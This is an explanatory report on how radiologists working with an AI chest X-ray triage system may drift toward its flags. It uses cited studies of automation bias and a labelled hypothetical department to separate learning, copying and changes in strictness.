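# Drift of radiologists' chest X-ray readings toward an AI triage system's flags

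## How chest X-rays are read with an AI triage system

A chest X-ray is a flat image of the lungs, heart, ribs and upper spine. Doctors order one for complaints such as breathlessness, chest pain or a lasting cough. A radiologist, a doctor who specialises in interpreting medical images, examines the X-ray and writes a report. An AI triage system is a program that analyses each X-ray before the radiologist opens it and flags the ones that look urgent. The radiologist sees the flag as a mark on the image, an alert, or a higher place in the reading queue.

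A radiologist who works with an AI triage system for months may come to agree with it more often. This can be partly learning, as the flags draw attention to faint nodules that the radiologist used to miss and later finds unprompted, and partly deference to the AI. Both raise the rate of agreement, so that rate alone cannot distinguish them. The difference matters for patients whose films the AI gets wrong, because hospitals rely on the radiologist to catch those errors. No published study appears to have tracked how radiologists' readings of chest films with the AI output hidden change over months of live use. The evidence therefore comes from related cases, such as studies of other types of scan, shorter periods and simulated reading sessions.

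### From the X-ray room to the signed report

Sridharan, Png and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times*, describe how chest X-rays are handled at a large Singapore hospital, whose radiologists reported 145,063 of them in the year to April 2024. A radiographer takes the X-ray, which goes to the picture archiving and communication system (PACS), the software that stores images and lets radiologists view them. By default, X-rays wait there in order of arrival. In the AI workflow, each frontal X-ray also goes to a commercial program, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, which searches for ten findings, including pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall, which can collapse the lung), pleural effusion (fluid in the same space), nodules and an enlarged heart.

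For each finding, the program computes a score that is in effect its estimate of the probability that the finding is present. It then compares the score with a threshold to give a yes or a no. The Singapore team fixed its thresholds before the study started.

The system then assigns each film one of four urgency levels based on the findings that pass the threshold. Pneumothorax or free air in the abdomen makes a film critical. A nodule, an effusion, an enlarged heart, a widened central chest or consolidation (airspaces full of fluid or pus) makes it urgent. Scarring, calcification or partial collapse of lung tissue makes it non-urgent, and a film with none of the ten findings counts as normal. Of the 1,054 films in the study, the system rated 28 critical, 442 urgent, 169 non-urgent and 415 normal, and these levels determined the order of the radiologists' worklist.

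The radiologist opens the next film on the list. In Singapore, the reporting screen shows each AI finding as a tag, with its probability and a heat map, which is a coloured overlay on the suspicious area. The radiologist accepts or rejects each tag, types in anything outside the ten findings, such as a catheter or a bone lesion, and finalises the report. The report carries the radiologist's name and is the hospital's reading of the film.

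### What the threshold decides

No threshold separates normal from abnormal films perfectly, because some normal films score high and some abnormal films score low. A hospital that lowers the threshold will flag more of the abnormal films but will also get more false alarms. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of abnormal films that the AI flags, and specificity is the share of normal films that it leaves unflagged. Both measures also apply to a radiologist, with "reports as abnormal" in place of "flags". Prevalence is the share of all films that are abnormal, and it depends on which patients the hospital X-rays.

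RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a guide from a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists test results for some recently cleared tools. BriefCase, a triage tool for pneumothorax, had a sensitivity of 94.2% and a specificity of 90.8% on 619 chest films. Annalise's tool for compression fractures of the spine had a sensitivity of 89.3% and a specificity of 89.0% on 589 films. In the test sets, 22% of BriefCase's films and 46% of Annalise's were positive. The share is usually lower in practice. *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* puts the reported prevalence of pathology on chest X-rays at 1% to 20%. When most films are normal, even a small error rate among the normal ones produces many false flags.

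### Three arrangements

Hospitals can use the AI for triage only, show its output to the radiologist during the reading, or reveal it after a first reading. This choice determines what the radiologist knows before forming an opinion.

US device law comes closest to defining "triage only". The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created a class for triage software when it cleared Viz.ai's ContaCT in February 2018, and wrote the class into its regulations two years later. Under the FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification Software* (2020), a triage device may notify clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting. It may not mark or highlight any part of the original image or remove a case from the reading queue. The FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the device gives no information from its analysis beyond triage and notification. Products in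 the class still differ. According to its FDA clearance, qXR-PTX-PE, which looks for pleural effusion and pneumothorax, gives a result for the whole film that radiologists can use to prioritise the worklist. Lunit INSIGHT CXR Triage flags films in the worklist without reordering them, according to the summary that Innolitics reproduces.

The eCFR, the US government's online text of federal regulations, has other classes for software that shows the radiologist what it found. One is for programs that direct attention to suspicious parts of an image, and another is for programs that also characterise the finding. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) ran two commercial chest X-ray products at two British hospital groups. Both products supplied a structured list of findings and extra images to view beside the original film. On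 the Singapore reporting screen, the radiologist likewise sees the film and the AI's opinion of it together.

When the hospital holds back the AI output, the radiologist forms an opinion of the X-ray before comparing it with the AI's result. Training in England's National Health Service (NHS) follows this model. Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease*, evaluated a £21 million programme to bring chest AI to 66 NHS trusts, the organisations that run hospitals. Trainers taught staff that the AI was only decision support and that they should look at its report after making their own assessment. If the two disagreed, staff were to follow a local procedure. Deployment delays kept the evaluators from observing the tools in clinical use, so their evidence covers what trusts taught, and what readers do may differ. Unless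 the software hides the AI result until the reader has recorded an opinion, this model depends on each reader following the instruction to look at the X-ray first.

Hospitals also combine these arrangements. Eight of the ten NHS imaging networks in the evaluation by Ramsay and colleagues used AI to prioritise films, in addition to whatever it showed at the reading stage. Woznitza, Smith and colleagues (2026) tested prioritisation separately in the LungIMPACT trial at five NHS trusts, reported in *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway*. AI was available throughout, and the researchers randomised by day whether it also reordered the queue. Across 93,326 films, prioritisation cut the median time from film to report from 47 hours to 34, but made no significant difference to the time to a CT scan or to a lung cancer diagnosis.

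Even when an AI system is used for "triage only", radiologists can infer something about its findings from the order of the queue. In the arrival-order session of the Singapore study, critical and normal films waited about equally long. Once the AI set the order, Sridharan and colleagues found a median of 19 minutes from the start of the session to a finished report for critical films, against 64 minutes for normal ones. A radiologist who knows the sorting rules can therefore guess, before opening a film near the top, that the AI suspects a pneumothorax or free abdominal air. With a tool like qXR-PTX-PE, a flag leaves only two possible findings. A film's place far down the list suggests that the AI found little or nothing. The inference is weaker where other factors also move films up, such as a request from the emergency department, or where several radiologists pick from a shared list.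 But a reader in an NHS network that prioritises by AI may know roughly what the program concluded before starting the assessment that is supposed to come first, in which case that assessment is not independent.

### The human reading as a check

*AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients*, a UK government announcement of June 2026, reports that chest X-ray AI is available in half of England's trusts, which together take more than 7 million chest X-rays a year across the service, and promises it to all of them by 2029. Adoption has grown quickly after a slow start. NHS England had hoped for deployment by December 2023, but only 24 of the 66 funded trusts had it running in November 2024. England has 124 acute trusts, according to *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, so "half" would be consistent with nearly all the funded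 trusts now using the AI. Availability is only a rough measure of use, because the announcement doesn't give the number of X-rays that readers reported with AI.

The risks listed in the FDA's 2020 order for these tools include failure to prioritise a film with a positive finding, which may delay or misdirect care, and delays to other patients' films when flagged ones are moved ahead. The order also lists the risk that clinicians will use the triage output for primary interpretation or as a diagnostic aid, outside its intended use. The formal remedies are performance testing and labelling. The larger safeguard is that the device is defined as working in parallel with the standard of care, so a radiologist reads every film whether or not the AI flags it. If the AI misses a pneumothorax, the patient's film is not moved up the queue but still gets the ordinary reading. This protects patients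 only to the extent that radiologists still read films as well as they did before the AI was introduced.

British policy also assumes that trained clinicians will still make every diagnostic decision, as the UK's digital government minister, Murray, wrote in *AI will never replace doctors*. At the 2026 European Congress of Radiology, the Oxford radiology professor Fergus Gleeson warned that clinicians who act on an algorithm's output, not the company that built it, will be responsible for the result, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Does AI toll the beginning of the end for chest x-ray reporting?*

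The clinical reason for having a radiologist check the AI's result is that people and programs tend to make mistakes on different films. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, described to Knowable Magazine a hypothetical AI that finds 95% of lung nodules on CT where radiologists find 90%. He expects the radiologist to find some of the 5% that the AI misses. In the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays, 558 people were diagnosed with lung cancer. The AI had called a film normal for 55 of them, and the radiology report had called 22 of those 55 abnormal. The median time to diagnosis was 50 days for these 22 people and 177 days for the 33 whose film both had called normal. This comparison is rough because some of the cancers may not have been visible on the film, "abnormal" could refer to something other than the cancer, and the reports were not necessarily independent readings, since AI was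 available in both arms of the trial. Even so, human readers flagged a fair number of patients whom the AI alone would have passed.

In breast screening, "triage" can mean that some images are never read by a human. Yao and Chae (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, discuss a retrospective Norwegian study in which only examinations that the AI rated high-risk would go to a radiologist. This could cut human reading by about 70%, but would miss 2.7% of the cancers that screening had detected. With the kind of chest X-ray triage described here, the hospital still pays for a human to read every film, partly to protect against the AI's errors.

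### An invented department

The calculations later in this report use a hypothetical department that reads 10,000 chest films, of which 1,000 (10%) are abnormal. Its AI has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. Its radiologist, reading without the AI, has 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The prevalence and the AI's accuracy are within or close to the published ranges above, but the radiologist's accuracy is an assumption.

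| | 1,000 abnormal films | 9,000 normal films |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 900 true flags, 100 misses | 900 false flags, 8,100 unflagged |
| Radiologist without the AI | 800 reported, 200 missed | 450 false alarms, 8,550 called normal |

The AI misses half as many abnormal films as the radiologist but raises twice as many false alarms. It classifies 90% of abnormal films and 90% of normal films correctly, yet only half of its 1,800 flags are right. That share depends heavily on how common abnormal films are. If only 1% of the films were abnormal, the same AI would raise 90 true flags and 990 false ones, so about one flag in twelve would be right.

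A film's place in the queue indicates how likely it is to be abnormal before the radiologist reads it. By the department's figures, 10% of all films are abnormal, compared with 50% of the flagged films at the top of the list and about 1.2%, or roughly one in 82, of the films below them. The abnormal films in the lower group are the 100 that the AI missed. How many of them the radiologist reports depends on whether the radiologist and the AI tend to miss the same films.

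## What an independent reading is and what counts as drift

The radiologist in the invented department reports 80% of abnormal films. If that rate also holds for the 100 abnormal films that the AI missed, the radiologist reports 80 of them, and the other 20 are joint misses, which both call normal. The catch rate is the share of the AI's misses that the radiologist reports, here 80%. This calculation assumes that the radiologist does no worse on the abnormal films that the AI missed. People use "independence" for two different conditions that bear on this assumption.

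### Hidden output and unrelated errors

An independent reading is a radiologist's impression of a film formed without any knowledge of the AI output for that film.

The other condition concerns errors. Let D be the film's true state (normal or abnormal), R the radiologist's call and A the AI output. The errors are conditionally independent when

P(R, A | D) = P(R | D) × P(A | D)

The radiologist's and the AI's readings are independent if, among films with the same true state, the probability of any pair of results is the product of the two separate probabilities. On the department's abnormal films, the radiologist misses 20% and the AI misses 10%, so with independent readings both miss 0.20 × 0.10 = 2%, or 20 in 1,000. The radiologist then reports 80% of the abnormal films that the AI flagged and 80% of those it didn't.

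The formula treats normal and abnormal films separately because two competent readers will often agree simply because both are right. The AI flags 18% of the department's films, and the radiologist reports 12.5% as abnormal. Two readers who called films abnormal at random at those rates would agree on 74.0% of them. The radiologist and the AI agree on 84.8%, and the whole difference arises because both readings depend on whether the film is actually abnormal.

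In *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026), Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi list conditional independence among the usual assumptions of research on human-AI decisions. They link it to an idealised setting in which the human and the AI each form a judgement without the other's output, and they accept that many real deployments may not fit. Errors can still be related when the output is hidden, as Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi explained for computer aids in breast screening in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems* (2003). When reader and program work separately, the reader's chance of missing a cancer depends on the film and not on the program's result. But some films are harder than others, so the probability that both miss is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance term, which is positive when the films that are hard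 for one are also hard for the other.

Suppose that 200 of the department's 1,000 abnormal films show a faint abnormality and 800 show an obvious one. The AI misses 80 of the faint films and 20 of the obvious ones, and the radiologist misses 120 and 80, so their totals are still 100 and 200. The radiologist never sees the AI output, and within each group their errors are independent. Both therefore miss 48 of the faint films (40% × 60% of 200) and 2 of the obvious ones (2.5% × 10% of 800). They now share 50 misses instead of 20, and the radiologist catches 50% of the AI's misses instead of 80%, even though the AI has not influenced the radiologist's readings.

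Software engineers ran into the same problem in a 1986 experiment, cited in *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser, 2026). They put 27 independently developed versions of a program through a million tests each. The versions failed together substantially more often than they would have if their failures had been independent.

The evidence is mixed on whether AI programs and radiologists tend to miss the same findings on chest X-rays. *A Systematic Review*, which covers studies of AI and lung nodules, reports that both struggle with hazy "ground-glass" nodules and with nodules behind the heart or diaphragm. In one study they found only 21% to 22% of the nodules in those two areas. *Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm* compared an AI with the radiologists of the NLST, a large American lung screening trial. The radiologists had missed 8 of 65 nodules, and the AI found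 7 of the 8. According to the review, the AI missed 9 nodules in all, so if the errors were unrelated, about 1.1 nodules would have been missed by both, close to the actual one. Of 48 cancers in the same study, the AI missed 12 and the radiologists missed 7. Both missed 4 of the same cancers, compared with the 1.75 expected if the errors were unrelated. An overlap of four or more would occur by chance about one time in 18, so this is only weak evidence that the AI and the radiologists have difficulty with the same cancers.

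Breast screening provides larger numbers. *AI for interpreting screening mammograms* (Jiang, Gandomkar and colleagues, 2024) tested two AI models on 729 cancers from an Australian programme in which two radiologists read each mammogram independently. One model detected 83.0% of the cancers that both radiologists had missed and 89.5% of those that screening had caught. The other detected 79.8% and 87.3%. The radiologists had not used these models, so the models probably did worse on the missed cancers because some cancers are harder for both radiologists and AI to detect.

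A department that overlooks shared errors will trust agreement too much. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) uses the term "correlation neglect" for treating the AI's signal and one's own as conditionally independent when the two overlap, which counts some of the evidence twice. When the invented radiologist and the AI both call a film normal, it is abnormal about once in 386 times if their errors are unrelated, but about once in 155 times in the faint-film example.

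A radiologist who no longer trusts the AI may see every flag and ignore them all. Those readings are not independent, because the radiologist knew the AI's output, but their errors may be no more related to the AI's errors than if the output had been hidden.

### Effects on this film and on later ones

Same-film influence is the effect of seeing the AI output for a film on the reading of that film. To measure it, researchers need to know what the same person would have concluded without the output. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images. The experts first worked alone and then, after a two-week break, judged the same images with an AI's estimate in view. One standard measure of influence is the weight of advice:

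(F − I) / (A − I)

The weight of advice is (F − I) / (A − I), where I is the expert's initial estimate, A is the advice and F is the final estimate. An expert who goes from 40% to 50% after seeing an AI estimate of 60% has a weight of 0.5. A weight of zero means the expert ignored the advice, and a weight of one means the expert fully adopted it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted a related statistical model to their data and found that the AI's estimate counted for nearly as much as the expert's initial estimate.

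They also counted how often wrong AI advice overturned a correct first answer, a form of automation bias, and put the rate at about 7%. Some of these reversals may have had nothing to do with the AI, because people also change their estimates when they look at an image again.

Seeing no flag can also affect a reading, if the radiologist then searches the film less carefully. For this reason, Strigini and colleagues warn that a reader given wrong advice may perform differently than they would have with no advice.

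Carry-over is the effect of earlier work with the AI on how a radiologist reads films whose AI output is hidden. *Tool and Trainer?* (He, Li and colleagues, 2025) separated it from same-film influence in an experiment with 336 medical trainees. They learned to tell malignant from benign nodules on lung CT in a 25-minute workshop on 10 cases, then judged 30 scans. Those who never had AI were right 67.8% of the time. Trainees who had it only while judging the 30 scans reached 75.5%, mostly through same-film influence, though they may also have learned from it as they went. Trainees who had it only in the workshop reached 71.0% without help, and that smaller gain is carry-over. The participants were novices, so the effect sizes are weak evidence about experienced radiologists after months of use.

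### Changes in skill and in strictness

Carry-over was helpful in that experiment, but it can also be harmful, as with deskilling, the loss of unaided ability after a period of relying on a tool. Deskilling does not by itself raise agreement with the AI. If the invented radiologist's unaided sensitivity fell to 70% and specificity to 90%, with errors still unrelated to the AI's, agreement would drop from 84.8% to 80.4%. Copying the AI on a little over 22% of films would bring it back to 84.8%. A department's agreement rate could therefore stay the same while a radiologist became both less skilled and more deferential.

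A radiologist can also change the threshold for calling a film abnormal, with no change in skill. A radiologist who requires stronger evidence raises fewer false alarms but misses more disease. If the invented radiologist's sensitivity falls from 80% to 70% and specificity rises from 95% to 97.5%, agreement with the AI rises to 85.8%, because nine films in ten are normal and the two now agree on more of those.

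A shift of this kind can occur alongside a gain in accuracy. In the study by He and colleagues, trainees who used AI only while judging the scans were more accurate overall than those with no AI, and a larger share of their malignant calls were correct. But the share of cancers they found was 8.3 percentage points lower, a drop that can't be seen from overall accuracy alone.

### Two routes to 87% agreement

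Suppose the department measures agreement again after a year and finds that it has risen from 84.8% to about 87%. The radiologist may have improved to 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, with errors still unrelated to the AI's. In that case, both report 810 of the abnormal films and both miss 10. Of the normal films, both call 7,857 normal and both wrongly report 27. They agree on 8,704 of the 10,000 films, or 87.0%.

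The other possibility is that the radiologist has not improved but copies the AI output on 15% of films (the copying share, c), regardless of what they show, and judges the rest independently. The radiologist and the AI agree on all of the copied films and 84.8% of the others, so the overall agreement rate is 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.848, or 87.1%. Both miss 10% of the copied abnormal films, because that is the share the AI misses, and 2% of the other abnormal films. Together they miss 0.15 × 0.10 + 0.85 × 0.02, or 3.2%, of all abnormal films.

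| Radiologist | Sensitivity | Specificity | Agreement with AI | Joint misses per 1,000 abnormal films | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 95% | 84.8% | 20 | 80% |
| Improved | 90% | 97% | 87.0% | 10 | 90% |
| Copies on 15% of films | 81.5% | 94.3% | 87.1% | 32 | 68% |
| Stricter, same skill | 70% | 97.5% | 85.8% | 30 | 70% |

The two routes end at nearly the same agreement rate, but the radiologist who copies the AI has more than three times as many joint misses as the one who improves, so agreement alone cannot identify drift. Overall sensitivity cannot identify it either, because copying raises the radiologist's sensitivity slightly, from 80% to 81.5%. The AI finds more abnormal films than the radiologist does, so copying its answers adds more true findings than it loses.

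This ambiguity appears in studies of real readers. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026) followed radiologists who used an AI to read CT scans for clots in the lung arteries. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive results in the first year and 12% in the second, and the researchers suggest learning and automation bias as possible reasons. Luis and colleagues found rising agreement at one of two British sites in simulated chest X-ray sessions. They acknowledge that they could not tell well-placed trust from automation bias because they did not know the correct reading of each film.

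A reader drifts toward the flags when, over time, their findings come to agree with the AI output more than the accuracy of both explains. Drift is easier to see when we separate the reader's misses by whether the AI was right. The improved radiologist misses 10% of abnormal films whether or not the AI flagged them, and the strict one misses 30% either way. The copying radiologist misses 17% of the flagged films and 32% of the unflagged ones. The 15-point gap equals the share of films on which this radiologist copies the AI.

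Strigini and colleagues call this gap a "coherence index". They prefer that cautious name because a mixture of easy and hard films can produce a gap even if the AI has no influence on the radiologist. In the faint-film example, the radiologist never sees the AI's output, yet misses 17% of the abnormal films the AI flagged and 50% of those the AI missed, a gap of 33 points. A single measurement of the gap therefore proves little. If the gap grows on comparable films and with the same version of the AI, drift becomes a likely explanation. AI-withheld films, on which the AI runs but its output stays hidden until the radiologist records a reading, can then show how much of the growth is carry-over.

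Useful learning can also widen the gap. Suppose the radiologist learns from the flags to see the kinds of nodule that the AI finds, but gets no better at seeing the kinds it misses. The radiologist's sensitivity could rise to 90% while the catch rate stayed at 80% and joint misses stayed at 20. The gap would widen to 11 points, but this is not drift, because shared accuracy would explain the whole gap and the catch rate would not fall as it does when the radiologist copies the AI.

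### Hard cases

**An update moves the AI toward the radiologists.** This could happen if the vendor retrained the program on radiologists' reports, which contain the radiologists' mistakes. Suppose the new version still misses 100 of the department's abnormal films, but 60 of those, up from 20, are films the radiologist also misses. Agreement rises to 85.6%, and the radiologist's catch rate on films the AI misses falls from 80% to 40%. The radiologist has not changed, so this is not drift toward the flags. Running both versions on the same stored films would show whether the update caused the change.

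Amoei and colleagues use a broader term, "complementarity drift", which covers both a model whose errors shift toward the cases clinicians get wrong and users who learn to defer to the model. The term is useful because a model update that causes this shift harms the department more than a radiologist who copies the AI's flags. An update cannot explain the rise in agreement in the study by Luis and colleagues, since neither vendor changed its model during the study.

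**The reader knows the AI's typical errors and overrides only those.** Suppose 70 of the AI's 100 misses lie behind the heart. The radiologist has noticed this, so she searches that area unaided and finds 56 of the 70 (80%). She adopts the AI's output everywhere else, so the other 30 misses go unreported and the catch rate is 56%. This is drift, even though her overrides are skilful. A radiologist who reads the whole film as before and also looks harder behind the heart has not drifted, and will catch more of the AI's errors than before.

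Some of the trainees studied by He and colleagues came closer to this second kind of reader. All of them had AI while judging the scans, and some had also had it in the workshop. When the AI was right, the trainees who had it in the workshop disagreed with it in 15.5% of cases, compared with 22.8% for the others. When it was wrong, both groups disagreed with it about two-thirds of the time, so the workshop group's extra agreement was with correct answers.

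**The reader never sees a mark but reads flagged films first.** A radiologist who knows how the list works might report a doubtful shadow near the top, where half of the films are abnormal, and dismiss the same shadow near the bottom. These readings are not independent, because the film's place in the queue creates same-film influence. This becomes drift if the radiologist relies more on the order over the months. A radiologist who doesn't know that the AI sorted the list reads independently. But if tiredness causes more misses late in a session, the radiologist's errors will still be related to the AI's, because every abnormal film that the AI missed is in the later part.

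**The AI is more accurate than the reader who defers to it.** If the AI has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity, it beats the radiologist on both. A radiologist who adopts every result now misses 100 abnormal films instead of 200 and raises 270 false alarms instead of 450. Deferring may be a sensible way to be right more often, but it is still drift, because the radiologist's findings follow the AI output even where it is wrong. Campagner and colleagues show that a human and an AI can do better together than either does alone only if one of them recognises and corrects the other's errors. In their analysis of seven clinical case studies, they describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong advantage for the AI erodes human correction. In this example the radiologist corrects nothing, so all 100 of the AI's misses become joint misses. By the department's figures, a radiologist who kept reading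 independently would have reported 80 of them.

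## How a flag changes a reading, and why the effect may grow

A radiologist who ignored every flag would gain nothing from the AI, so flags ought to change some readings. How far a flag should move the radiologist's opinion depends on its likelihood ratio, which is the share of abnormal films that the AI flags divided by the share of normal films that it flags. In the invented department those shares are 90% and 10%, so the ratio is 9. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, multiplies the odds by that number:

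odds after the flag = odds before the flag × 9

If a radiologist thinks there is a 10% chance that a film is abnormal, the odds are 1 to 9. A flag multiplies the odds by 9, which raises the chance to 50%. If the AI doesn't flag the film, the odds are multiplied by one-ninth (10% divided by 90%), and the chance falls to about 1.2%. If she reports a film as abnormal whenever the chance exceeds 30%, two films that looked the same to her would get different reports when only one is flagged, and both reports would be reasonable.

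The ratio of 9 applies only if the flag adds something to what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose her 10% suspicion comes from a shadow where a rib crosses a blood vessel, and the AI reacts to the same shadow. Among films with a shadow like this, the AI might flag 95% of the abnormal ones and 60% of the normal ones. The ratio for these films is about 1.6, so her suspicion should rise only to 15%. If she multiplies by 9, she counts the same shadow twice and her suspicion rises to 50%.

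The order in which people see evidence also often affects their conclusions, though under Bayes' rule it shouldn't. Someone who sees a figure before making an estimate tends to start from that figure and adjust too little, which psychologists call anchoring. If radiologists anchor on the AI, a flag that is on the screen when the film opens will affect them more than the same flag shown after they form a first opinion. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* cites laboratory experiments by Drew, Kunar and others suggesting that people over-rely on computer marks most when the marks appear together with the image. In a department where the AI reorders the worklist, radiologists get the hint even earlier, before the film opens.

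### Readings when the AI is wrong

Researchers often test how much readers depend on an AI by deliberately giving them wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues did this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, from 81.3% to 24.8% among moderately experienced ones, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. Long experience therefore gave only partial protection, but the size of the fall is a poor guide to daily practice, because the AI was simulated and few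 hospitals would keep a real one that was wrong on 12 of 40 cases.

The "AI" label may have little to do with how a flag changes a reading. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians human-written diagnostic advice and labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice made the physicians significantly less accurate under either label, according to *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026). *The Added Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Physicians' Performance*, a review of studies on chest CT and chest X-ray, adds that the less experienced physicians in Gaube's study were more likely to accept the advice.

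In *Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026), ten readers from the NHS breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial Lunit program that marks suspicious areas and scores them from 0 to 100. The researchers had chosen many mammograms that the program misread. It missed 14 of the 40 cancers and wrongly marked 14 of the 20 mammograms without cancer.

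On the 14 mammograms where the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. On the 14 where the AI had raised a false alarm, their specificity rose from 21% to 39%. One normal mammogram, reproduced in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, had three false AI marks, with scores of 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers wrongly marked an area on it when they read it alone, but only two did so with the AI. The low scores may have reassured them.

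Readers who had become stricter by the second round would also have missed more cancers and raised fewer false alarms. Everyone read without AI first, so the design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look at the same cases. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, another experiment on a set with many cancers, found changes in the same directions, with sensitivity 7% lower and specificity 28% higher with AI support. AI may make breast readers stricter in general, with the largest effect on cancers it does not mark.

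Lemke and colleagues found that radiologists sometimes raised more false alarms on chest X-rays when they used AI. EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy* reports that five radiologists in Munich with one to six years of experience read the X-rays of 1,200 consecutive patients five times, once alone and once with each of four commercial AI tools, with 14 days between sessions. No tool consistently improved accuracy. For pleural effusions and lung nodules, several pairings of radiologist and tool were less accurate than the radiologist alone, because the radiologist reported more findings that were not there. Four of the five nevertheless felt more confident with AI. The researchers checked the readings against the final clinical report, with CT where a patient had one, so some findings counted as false may have been real ones that the clinical report had missed.

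The difference in experience could explain why the Munich radiologists accepted false flags and the British breast readers did not. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on 20 brain scans, some of which had false AI marks. Inexperienced readers rated those scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and 7 of 30 with it. The number fell from 18 to 14 for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 19 for very experienced readers. Each group had only about three readers, so one unusual reader could produce much of this pattern.

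In *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2025), three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays, 120 of which showed a single nodule or mass. The researchers simulated an AI with 80% sensitivity and 80% specificity by displaying boxes on the X-rays, but left 12 of the X-rays with nodules with no box at all. One radiologist found 8 of those 12 nodules with the display off and only 2 with it on. The other two did slightly better with it on, finding 8 instead of 7 and 7 instead of 5.

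The problem would not have shown up in the overall figures. Across all 120 nodule films, the sensitivity of the radiologist who followed the boxes rose from 79.2% without the boxes to 80.8% with them, and specificity rose from 63.3% to 81.7%. The copying radiologist in the invented department shows the same pattern.

### Where radiologists look

A reader can miss an unmarked abnormality by not looking at it, or by looking at it and dismissing it. Taib and colleagues tracked the readers' eye movements. On the cancers that the AI had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations (pauses of the eye) per second with AI and 0.47 without. On the wrongly marked mammograms, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds with AI and 0.56 without. Hall (2026) reports in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias* that gaze changed only when the AI was wrong.

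The researchers take the fixation data as a sign that readers searched less. But the readers made only about 6% fewer fixations per second, which seems too small a drop to explain a 32-point fall in sensitivity. Some readers probably looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it. If so, telling readers to search the whole image would solve only part of the problem.

Detection can improve while the search narrows. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers and colleagues found that 12 breast screening radiologists detected cancer more accurately with AI, and spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The researchers call this a more efficient search, which it is as long as the AI marks the right places.

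In the chest X-ray pilot by Matsumoto and colleagues, the three radiologists reached the nodule 1.3 seconds sooner when the film had correct boxes, but they spent 4.9 seconds longer on the film and covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs. The boxes always appeared in the first session, when the radiologists were new to the set-up, so unfamiliarity could explain the extra time and coverage. The main analysis also left out films without a box, where a shorter search would do the most harm.

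### Radiologists who give the AI too little weight

The largest experiment on chest X-rays seems to contradict much of this. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) had 227 radiologists read X-rays of Stanford patients, sometimes with an AI's estimate of the probability of each finding and sometimes without. The researchers also varied whether the radiologists saw the patient's clinical history, and judged accuracy against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists.

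The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When the radiologists could see its estimates, the gap between their probabilities and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but their average accuracy did not improve. Access to clinical history cut their average error by 4.0%.

To explain this, Agarwal and colleagues fitted a version of Bayes' rule in which people can give the wrong weight to each piece of evidence:

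log(odds after) = d × log(odds before) + b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output)

Someone who follows Bayes' rule has b = 1 and d = 1, and uses a likelihood ratio that accounts for any overlap with what they have already seen. In the model that best fitted the radiologists, the weight on the AI (b) was 0.26 and the weight on their own evidence (d) was 0.88. The researchers call a b smaller than d "automation neglect". The table applies these weights to the invented department's AI, but only as an illustration, because the radiologists in the experiment saw probabilities instead of flags.

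| Radiologist's estimate before the AI output | After a flag: Bayes' rule | After a flag: measured weights | No flag: Bayes' rule | No flag: measured weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20% | 1.2% | 7.6% |
| 40% | 86% | 55% | 7% | 28% |
| 80% | 97% | 86% | 31% | 66% |

Radiologists in the experiment also counted the same cue twice. Of the models the researchers compared, the best fit was one in which radiologists treat the AI's estimate as unrelated to what they saw on the film. When the AI estimated a 20% to 60% chance of a finding, the radiologists raised their own estimates on average, although someone who allowed for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would have lowered them. AI help therefore made readings worse when the AI was unsure. It made them better when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

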